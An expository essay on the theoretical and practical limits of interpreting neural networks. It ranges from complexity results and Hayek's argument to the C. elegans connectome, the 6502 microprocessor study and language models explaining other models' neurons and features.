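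A problem belongs to the class NP if a correct solution is easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these classes to test the common belief that some kinds of model are easier to interpret than others. In its example, a journal uses a machine to accept or reject papers, and an author asks why the machine rejected a paper. The author might want to know the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, or the shortest list of facts about the paper that was enough for the machine to reject it. The study works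 out how hard such questions are for decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), for perceptrons (which compare one weighted sum with a threshold) and for neural networks with hidden layers.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of input features that settles it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
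| Does this particular set of features settle it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, are easy to check. Σ₂ᵖ problems probably remain hard even for someone who can instantly get the answer to any NP problem. #P problems involve counting solutions.

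Neural networks are never easier than the other two models in this table and are usually harder, which supports the common belief. But some questions are hard even for simpler models. Counting the inputs that a perceptron accepts is in the same complexity class as counting those that a deep network accepts, though a perceptron is one of the simplest models. Barceló and colleagues claim only that this definition of interpretability matches much of what people already believed, not that it is the right one.

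Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the inside of a network. A typical one is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. This is NP-hard, and several versions that require the circuit to match the network on every input are harder still. Many of these problems stay hard even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size, or if the algorithm may occasionally fail. Restricting the problems to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty either, although Barceló and colleagues had found some questions about inputs that are easier for shallow networks than for deep ones. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves an even stronger hardness result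 for a related search in an abstract model of neurons.

A network of 100 neurons has 2^100 sets of neurons that might be the circuit. If the only way to find the circuit were to try every set, a searcher who became a billion times faster could handle about 130 neurons instead of 100.

Some useful queries are tractable, however. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that works on its own and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though it may also contain neurons it doesn't need. Binary search can find one. With the neurons listed in any order, the empty network fails and the full network works, so at some point in the list adding a single neuron turns a failing circuit into a working one. The search tests the first half of the list, then looks for that point within the first half if the test succeeds and within the second half if it fails. Repeating this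 step isolates a neuron whose removal breaks the circuit, which takes about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. The result is less informative than the smallest circuit, but an engineer can still use it to identify a neuron to remove to disable that circuit.

### From the worst case to trained networks

If a problem is NP-hard, every fast algorithm for it fails on some cases, but those cases may be rare, and a particular network may not be one of them. Training illustrates this. It is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units can fit a set of examples perfectly. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits this result to Blum and Rivest and warns that it concerns the worst case. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that training two-layer networks is NP-hard even if each example consists of only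 two numbers. Yet companies routinely succeed in training enormous networks, partly because they don't need a perfect fit and can make the network bigger when training goes badly.

People who interpret networks have less freedom, since they usually can't choose how the network is built. They can settle for an easier question, as with quasi-minimal circuits, or use what they know about the network's structure. Simas (2026) takes the second approach in *Less Is Harder Than More*. For a system described by a compact circuit, checking whether an input can be deleted without ever changing a decision is coNP-complete. Simas nevertheless settled the question for a classifier of handwritten digits whose input was 16 image blocks with four possible values each, or about 4.3 billion combinations. The classifier was a decision tree, whose leaves divided the combinations into boxes with one prediction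 each, so Simas only had to compare the boxes. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every decision on 510 test images, but preserving every decision across all the combinations required fifteen, so anyone relying on the test images would have wrongly declared four blocks unnecessary.

*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows that explaining how a model treats only realistic inputs can be harder than explaining how it treats all inputs, including absurd ones. Suppose a decision tree tells images of 0 from images of 1. If all possible images count, it is easy to find a set of pixels that settles the tree's decision and in which every pixel is needed. To consider only realistic images, you need a second model that recognises them, and that model may have to be a large neural network. The explanation then depends on both models, and finding it becomes NP-hard.

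Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about real networks to make safe assumptions about them. They add that experiments suggest worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on the difficulty in practice, citing studies in which automatic methods found circuits that didn't match the network's behaviour. The first point is reasonable, but the second claims too much, because a crude method can also fail on an easy problem.

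Ordinary training is very unlikely to put a strong cipher, the most extreme kind of opacity, in a network by accident, though a person could put one there deliberately. Training does not pick networks at random or to frustrate a reader. It also works by small corrections, and a cipher gives no sign that a correction has helped, because a key with 255 correct bits and one wrong bit still produces gibberish. The addition network's circuit, by contrast, grew gradually over thousands of passes. But ordinary networks can still be hard to read without a cipher, as ARC found with 432 weights that training had also set in small steps.

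Researchers can now get guarantees for some real circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers, programs that prove facts about a network's output over a whole range of inputs. The verifier checks whether any input in the range makes the proposed circuit's output differ from the full network's by more than a set tolerance. On standard vision networks, circuits found by testing sample inputs could stop matching the full network after tiny changes to the image. The new method produced circuits that provably matched it throughout the chosen range.

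Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of a "minimal" circuit, using a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂. Its six parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or. The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks it | parts 1 to 5 |
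| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | part 1 |

Parts 2 and 4 together are a correct account of how the network could get its answer, and so is part 1 alone. A search that stops at parts 2 and 4 would miss the simpler account. Stronger kinds of minimality also require more computation. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the network's size for a quasi-minimal circuit, but may grow with the square of the size for a locally minimal one, and each check can be slow. The guarantees for input changes also cover only regions around chosen images, far less than all the inputs a network might receive.

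### A simple rule that nobody can prove things about

The Collatz conjecture involves no secret key and no neural network, yet no one has proved it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Computers have checked every starting number up to at least 2^68 without finding an exception. On average, two halvings follow each tripling, so a typical round multiplies the number by about three quarters. That is a decent explanation of why the numbers tend to fall, but an average can't rule out a rare exception.

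Some people cite this example to explain why they doubt that anyone could prove a finished language model safe. If mathematicians can't settle how such a short rule behaves, they argue, billions of weights that nobody designed will probably contain something just as hard to analyze. They recommend building systems by methods that keep proofs easy, as engineers do for critical software. But the example doesn't show that greater capacity is useless, since a better mathematician might prove the conjecture. However, John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle the question for every rule of a broad class that includes this one, and that limit applies to all minds that work by computation.

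A single pass through a network is easier to analyze because it always ends after a fixed number of steps, and in principle you could check every possible input. A language model that keeps reading its own output and can store unlimited notes is more like the Collatz problem, because its running time has no limit set in advance.

### Systems that have to run their course

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its later states much faster than by running every step. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without following it day by day, but an irreducible process has no such shortcut. Some writers on AI safety expect an AGI interacting with the world to be irreducible, as ecosystems often seem to be, and conclude that detailed interpretability won't help much. If the AGI is irreducible, the best way to find out what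 it will do in an environment is to run it there, and studying its circuits won't save any time.

If the premise is right, the limit applies to an AGI predicting itself as much as to people predicting it. (Shane Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must themselves be complex sets a related limit.) But the conclusion covers only detailed prediction. People who can't predict every detail of a system may still be able to explain how it works or predict its broad behaviour. Nobody can forecast the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead, but as Finzi and colleagues point out, an observer can still learn how often it will visit each region. People who can't simulate a huge board in Conway's Game of Life can still recognise gliders, small patterns that travel across it, and learn what happens when they collide. Similarly, an engineer doesn't need to predict a model's next thousand actions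 to find out whether one of its answers depended on a user's name.

This reply works only for systems that have something like gliders, and the models trained on rule 30 found nothing similar. Broad regularities are also least useful for rare events, such as a single disastrous failure in a system that behaves well in millions of other cases.

More computing power can even make such regularities unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues trained two kinds of model on rule 54. One had to give the final row directly, while the other could write out the intermediate steps. With little computing power, the first kind did better and its description grew longer, probably because it was learning more about gliders and their collisions. Above a certain threshold, the second kind suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because it had learned to apply the basic rule repeatedly. The team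 considers this case unusual and expects more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data. But in this experiment, the stronger model could predict the final row without the concepts a person would use to explain it.

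## A human brain studying a worm's, and its own

The limits from cryptography and complexity theory apply to particular kinds of question. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about how the brain produces the mind, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued for a much broader limit, that no mind can fully explain itself or anything as complex as itself. If he was right, people will never fully explain a human brain, and an AGI will never fully explain its own network, however capable it becomes.

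### Hayek's argument

Hayek thought that explaining something means building a model of it in the brain. Someone with the model can identify which elements an outcome depends on and work out how the outcome would change if one of them changed. Hayek treated this as a kind of classification, because the brain sorts each element by the effects it would have in different situations.

1. To explain an object, a mind has to classify it.
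2. Anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects it classifies.
3. Nothing is more complex than itself.

By this argument, no mind can fully explain itself or another mind of the same complexity. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it could not fully explain itself.

Hayek supports the second premise with a counting argument. If an object can have or lack each of n properties, he measures its complexity by n. He measures the classifier's complexity by the number of different responses it needs, which is at least 2^n because each combination of properties requires its own response. For 20 properties, that is about a million. His example is a calculating machine that can display numbers up to 999,999,999. There are 500 million ways to reach that number by adding two different numbers, and almost as many ways to reach the one below it, so the number of calculations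 the machine can perform is far greater than the largest number it can display.

A full explanation, for Hayek, was one in purely physical terms, detailed enough to predict what a brain will do in particular circumstances. He contrasted this with an "explanation of the principle". Most people can explain in principle how a clock works without being able to predict exactly where the hands of a particular clock will be. He believed people could explain the brain in this weaker sense, and he tried to do so in his book. His limit therefore applies to detailed prediction and does not rule out a short, true explanation.

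The counting argument is flawed because it measures the object and the classifier in different units. A row of 20 lamps, one for each property, can show about a million patterns, so a classifier needs no more parts than the object has properties. If we instead count possible states for both, there are also about a million possible objects. A more modest claim about storage still holds, because a mind with a finite memory can't hold a complete, up-to-date copy of that memory and still have room to think about it.

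### A worm with 302 neurons

Even if Hayek were right that a mind has to be more complex than what it understands, it wouldn't follow that greater complexity is enough. People who expect a more capable mind to understand networks more easily depend on something closer to this second claim, and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* provides a test of it. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or about 285 million times as many.

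Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, recount how a team led by John White spent 15 years producing it. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory wasn't enough, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. The diagram combines data from several animals and contains about 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one neuron releases a substance that affects another) and 600 direct electrical connections.

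Forty years later, biologists can explain parts of the worm's behaviour. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) cites its responses to touch as behaviour whose circuitry experiments have identified. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) models a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. The simulated neurons settle into a state that favours moving forwards, a bias that earlier research also found.

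Models of the whole animal do less well. Zanichelli and colleagues describe OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, which can simulate basic crawling, but its signals run only from the neurons to the body, so the worm's movements don't affect what it senses. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag path and some simple responses to its surroundings. Another group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. A real worm also searches for food, learns to avoid harmful smells, and sleeps, and no model reproduces all of this.

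### What the wiring diagram left out

The diagram records which neurons touch but often not what they do to each other. To find out, Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to switch on one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of those pairs were functionally connected, meaning a signal reliably got from one neuron to the other by some route.

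They then compared these measurements with a simulation based on the wiring, using the best available estimates of each connection's strength and whether it excites or inhibits. The simulation got some broad patterns right, but its predictions of response size were worse than simply using the average for every pair. Many directly connected neurons showed no reliable response to each other, and some pairs expected to respond weakly responded strongly. Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the measurements helped, but the match remained poor.

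Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate without wires. They release small molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and can affect neurons that the releasing cell doesn't touch. In mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this kind of release, the signals matched the wiring somewhat better. Neuropeptides can also reverse the apparent effect of a connection. A neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but it excites AIY because of a peptide signal. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this wireless network, which is dense and has a large, highly interconnected core.

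Recordings are also incomplete. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no dataset yet covers 90% of the neurons in the worm's whole body. One of the larger studies recorded about 150 head neurons in some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes each. Electrodes can measure a neuron precisely, but only in an immobilised worm and for one or a few cells at a time. Modellers therefore have to borrow many electrical properties from other species.

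Much of the difficulty in understanding the worm's brain therefore comes from a lack of access to it. Someone far more intelligent than any biologist still couldn't tell from the 1986 diagram alone which connections excite and which inhibit. A cleverer scientist might, however, invent better instruments sooner. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating the brain of any species, which means reproducing its inner workings in a computer.

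Artificial networks don't have this problem. Anyone with the file can read the strength and sign of every connection and record every activation without disturbing the network. A perfect simulation of the worm would give biologists the same access, but they would still have to work out how the network functions, as interpretability researchers do now.

### A microprocessor with nothing missing

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what neuroscience could achieve with complete access to a system. They chose the MOS 6502, the chip that powered the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's early games console. Engineers had already photographed the 6502, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected and built a simulator that tracked every one of them. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulator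 and treated the three games as an animal's behaviours. They then applied standard methods from neuroscience and compared the results with what engineers already knew about the chip.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors matter to only one game | They perform simple functions, such as parts of addition |
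| Compare activity with screen brightness | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The ones examined have no direct role in it |
| Look for rhythms in each region | Rhythms much like a brain's | They are by-products of the computation |
| Infer which regions influence which | Some real influences | The method also missed real influences |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

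The second method can give true but misleading results. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many for none. Some of the 186 in the table were necessary only for *Donkey Kong*, because that game happens to need an operation that the other two can do without while they start up. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that these transistors specialise in *Donkey Kong*.

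An engineer would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, perhaps by adding two stored numbers, and moves on to the next. Undergraduates learn this, so the human brain has enough capacity to understand the chip. The methods didn't produce that explanation even with all the usable data. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking", not because they lack the ability.

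Their suggestions for doing better mostly involve prior knowledge and control. Someone who knows that chips contain adders can look for one, and someone who can choose the program can make the chip do only addition. Nanda and colleagues had a similar advantage with the addition network, because they could use their hypothesis about its five frequencies to choose which parts to remove and predict the effect.

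The experiment has limits as evidence. Jonas and Kording applied the methods mechanically and only while the games were starting up, whereas a determined team would have followed up odd results with new experiments. Engineers had also designed the chip in separate modules with clear functions, and training doesn't necessarily produce such modules in a network. And because the study didn't compare analysts of different ability, it can't rule out that a much more capable one would have found the adders in the same data. The experiment does show that people can have all the data, and brains able to grasp the answer, and still not find it.

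### A program that contains its own description

Greater complexity may not be enough for understanding, but Hayek had a further argument that it is necessary. He reasoned that a finite brain couldn't fully explain how it represents the world, because the explanation would have to include a model of the brain's own modelling, then a model of that model, and so on for ever.

Computer science has a way around this regress. Consider the following instruction:

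Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction, including its quotation marks. The instruction uses the quoted phrase in two ways, as an order and as text to copy, so it doesn't need to contain a copy of itself inside a copy of itself. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own code.

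The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938, known as the recursion theorem. Let f be any procedure that a computer can carry out on a program's text and an input x. Then there is a program e such that

e(x) = f(e, x) for every input x.

If a program can analyse the text of other programs in some way, there is also a program that analyses its own text in that way. It could count its own instructions, for example, or simulate itself on a different input. So a program doesn't always have to be more complex than the one it analyses.

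Having the full text doesn't amount to understanding it. A language model with a file of its own weights would start with the same information as its makers (researchers have also trained models to explain themselves). Self-prediction also has a limit, because no method can always predict whether a program will answer yes or no. If one could, Kleene's theorem would let us write a program that applies the method to its own text and then gives the opposite of the predicted answer. An outsider can still find out what that program will answer by running a copy. Neither the limit nor the way around it depends on whether the predictor is more complex than the program.

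### Using paper, disks and other people

Hayek limited his conclusion to explanations that a brain produces using only itself. He accepted that people who knew the brain's general principles might build a machine that could predict its actions, just as they build calculators to solve problems they can't solve in their heads.

That exception covers a great deal. A computer can't hold a full copy of its current memory inside that memory, but it can save a copy to a larger disk and examine one part at a time. Biologists did something similar when they traced the worm's neurons on thousands of square centimetres of printed images. The computer's copy soon goes out of date as the computer runs, but a network's weights usually don't change after training, so a frozen copy of them is enough.

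Studying one part at a time makes reading even a huge network feasible. Language models read text in small units called tokens, and a model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Suppose an AI has a trillion weights and a window of a million tokens, and reads its own weights at one token each. It would need

10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 windows.

At one minute per window, a single copy of the AI would finish in just under two years, and a thousand copies working in parallel would take about 17 hours. (Real weights may need several tokens each, which would multiply these times by a small number.)

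The AI would then have to combine what it had read. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each window, or a billion tokens in total. Those notes fill 1,000 windows. If it summarises each of those windows in another 1,000 tokens, it has a million tokens, which fit into one window. But the AI has now compressed its weights by a factor of a million, and it had to decide what to leave out of the first notes before it had seen most of the network.

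That is a serious problem because a weight's role depends on other weights. Someone who read only the embedding of the addition network might discover that it arranges numbers in circles, but they couldn't tell whether the network then adds or subtracts the numbers, because the same circles would work for both. A reader who doesn't yet know what matters might leave the circles out of the notes.

Comparing every pair of windows directly would be much slower. A million windows form about 500 billion pairs, so at one minute per pair, a thousand copies would need about 950 years, and they could still miss mechanisms that might be spread over more than two windows. The AI could go back to the weights whenever it had a question about its notes, and it could run the network to see which parts were active together. Whether this works depends on how far the network divides into parts that someone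 can understand separately. A larger window would help, but we can't work out how large it has to be from reading speed alone.

### Why good predictors have to be complex

A theorem in computer science comes close to what Hayek was trying to prove. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that see the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor p that can learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself be about that complex:

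K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. The proof is short.

1. Take any predictor p and build a sequence in which every symbol is the opposite of what p guesses. The predictor gets every symbol wrong.
2. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.
3. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. So p can't be much simpler than n.

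This uses the same trick as the program that contradicts its own prediction. The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

The theorem is weaker than Hayek's claim in two respects. First, the predictor only has to be roughly as complex as the most complex sequences it must learn, and Legg shows that one slightly longer than n bits is enough. Second, the requirement applies only to a predictor that must learn *every* sequence up to that complexity. A predictor can learn a single sequence that is far more complex than itself. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random symbols and continues with only 0s, a program that always predicts 0 will make no mistakes after the random part. Similarly, a researcher who studies one network doesn't need a method that would work on every possible network.

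Legg's theorem doesn't show that AIs will inevitably become harder to interpret as they improve, though some people who discuss AI safety online argue that it does, because more capable AIs must be more complex. The theorem is about learning to predict an unknown sequence from its symbols. Someone who holds a network's weights already has the predictor and can run it, and the theorem sets no minimum on how complex that person has to be to explain the network.

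The first step of their argument is also weaker than it looks. Legg proved that one short, fixed program can learn any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. It tries all programs up to a growing length, which would take impractically long. Still, the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, so the theorem in this form doesn't explain why language models are large. Legg adds that similar results hold for complexity measures that include computing time, which are more relevant to real machines.

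A simpler reason to expect capable networks to be complex is that they contain more knowledge, which any complete account has to include. A larger network will therefore probably need a longer account, but a longer account isn't necessarily harder to understand. An encyclopedia is longer than a page of encrypted text but much easier to read. Whether people can understand a given part of a network depends on how training organised that part.

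One limit in Legg's paper applies to someone who has the predictor's full code. For any consistent system of mathematical axioms that can express the question, there is a value of n above which nobody can prove within that system that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices, this happens at an n of around 1,000 bits, about the length of two or three sentences of text. An AGI that relied on the same axioms would face the same limit, but the limit concerns only this extremely general guarantee.

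## One network explained by weaker and stronger models

Jonas and Kording didn't vary the ability of their analysts, but researchers who use language models as explainers can. They have weaker and stronger models describe the same network, then score all the descriptions in the same way. If the difficulty comes mostly from the limits of whoever is trying to understand the network, the scores should keep rising as the explainers get stronger.

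### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

In May 2023, OpenAI published a large study of this kind, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). It used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

1. Describe. The team runs GPT-2 on tens of thousands of short texts and picks out the ones that activate a given neuron most. GPT-4 sees these texts, with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
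2. Simulate. GPT-4 then gets only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
3. Score. The team compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The score is their correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds to the names of cities, and GPT-2 reads "The flight from Tokyo to Paris". Three possible descriptions would lead to different predictions:

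| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "city names" | Predicted from "Japan" | Predicted from "travel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| flight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| from | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Correlation | | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

"Japan" loses points for being too narrow and "travel" for being too broad.

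A stricter test puts the predicted activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and measures how much its output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give the formula, which amounts to

score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation).

A score of 1 means GPT-2 behaves exactly as before. A score of 0 means the description was no more useful than always assuming the average. This test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

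The team also tried explainers weaker than GPT-4 and paid people to write descriptions. More capable explainers scored higher on average, though Atkinson and Feucht call the improvement slow. GPT-4 still did worse than the people. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

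Changing what GPT-4 described raised scores much more than changing the explainer did. Superposition makes single neurons hard to describe, so Bills and colleagues also looked for *directions*, which are weighted mixtures of neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated the process. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for directions. A useless description scores about 0, so GPT-4 had gained only about 0.15 over a useless explainer on that layer's neurons. Part of the improvement from using directions comes from the search itself, which chose them for their high scores. But neither the explainer nor the network had changed, and the network evidently had parts that GPT-4 could describe well.

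### Where the gains level off

Most later studies describe features instead of neurons. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any one token. Each number in the list corresponds to a direction in the original layer, and these directions tend to have clearer meanings than single neurons.

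Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline for describing features. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, is given 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which a feature is active, and writes a description. Another model then has to use the description to tell new excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that don't. Larger explainers did better, but the gain levelled off, and Anthropic's Claude scored about the same as Llama 70B. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, reported that the models' descriptions were similar to those people found. It also estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

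*FADE* (2025), which tests descriptions in four ways, also found that stronger explainers write better ones. The smallest explainer tested, with about a billion weights, did far worse than the rest, largely because it often failed to answer in the required format, so its result reveals little about whether a small model can identify what a feature stands for. Descriptions also improved when the explainer was shown more excerpts.

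There are at least two ways to read the levelling off. The explainer never sees the network, only a few dozen excerpts and some activations, and no amount of intelligence can recover a pattern that the excerpts don't contain. The scoring may also hide differences between good explainers. If one of them writes a subtle description that the scoring model misapplies, the subtlety earns nothing. On either reading, the plateau comes from the test and doesn't show how much a strong model could learn about the network if it had more to work with. (Some researchers now let AI agents choose their own experiments, which removes the first restriction.)

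Paulo and colleagues also found that the same feature can be easy to describe by its effect on the output but hard to describe by the inputs that activate it. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. To describe those inputs, an explainer has to approximate everything the network computes before that point, which may be difficult if the network is very capable. An explainer describing the effect only has to identify the words the model produces.

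The form of a description can matter more than who writes it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had people judge descriptions of neurons in two vision networks. The best descriptions overall came from a simple method that writes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, which beat recent methods that use large language models to write prose. A phrase is a poor format for a neuron that responds strongly to dogs and less strongly to cats, however capable the writer. Earlier studies had usually shown raters only the images that activated a neuron most, so they didn't catch descriptions that also fit many images the neuron doesn't respond to.

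### Training a model to describe itself

In all these studies, the explainer looks at a network from outside. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has an advantage in explaining its own network. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The paper appeared in November 2025, and the team revised it in February 2026.

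The main target is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. At each of its 32 layers, it represents every token as a list of 4,096 activations, which a sparse autoencoder expands into about 131,000 features. A feature is active to the extent that the activations h point in the feature's direction v:

a = h · v

The explainer reads a question such as "What does ▢ mean at layer 12?", with the 4,096 numbers of v inserted at the box, where the model would normally receive a word. Training adjusts the explainer, but not the target, until the explainer's answers match a set of labels. So when Llama-3.1-8B explains itself, a retrained copy is describing the original, which Li and colleagues acknowledge isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

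The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public library of feature descriptions. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), that library relies on the method of Bills and colleagues, so the labels treated as correct answers were themselves generated by a language model and may be wrong.

Li and colleagues measured success in two ways. First, GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each answer matched the library's label. To check these ratings, they asked a person which answer was better in each of 100 pairs. The person's choice agreed exactly with the model's ratings on 64 pairs and was the opposite on only 3. Second, they used a simulator score like that of Bills and colleagues, which is the correlation between the real activations and those another model predicts from the description.

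The explainers were tested on 1,550 features left out of training, and on two kinds of list they had never trained on: the target's full activations at a token, and the difference between its activations on two similar sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome. A full activation is usually a mixture of many features, so it is harder to sum up in a phrase.

| Explainer | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Full activations (simulator) | Differences (simulator) |
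|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| The same, with light tuning | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random translation | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
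| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

All scores are out of 100. Llama-3-8B is the target's immediate predecessor, and the Instruct model is the target with extra training to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B is a model of similar size from Alibaba.

### Nearly nine times the size

The 70-billion-weight Llama is much more capable than the target, and Meta trained the two in the same way. A difference in training text therefore can't easily explain the results, although it could when OpenAI compared GPT-4 with weaker models. If capacity mattered most, the larger Llama should have come first, but it didn't. It came close on held-out features, at 74.1 against 76.2, but only with a good translation. On full activations it was far behind, at 33.8 against 49.7, and even lost to a simple lookup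 that finds the most similar feature in the training set and repeats its label.

Li and colleagues think that the explainer's score depends on how closely its activations resemble the target's. Measured on the same texts, the resemblance was about 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the Instruct model, 21% for the 70B model with the pre-trained translation, and close to zero for Qwen3-8B. The scores follow that order, with some exceptions.

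The explainer did not have to be the target model itself. Llama-3-8B came within one point of the target on all four measures. When the team repeated the first test with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-trained version of Gemma scored 57.1, well above Gemma itself at 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B at 34.5. This result contradicts the privileged access hypothesis as Li and colleagues word it. They suggest that the abilities Gemma gained from instruction training outweighed the slight mismatch in activations. Capability did help in this case, but the explainer already used nearly the same representations as the target.

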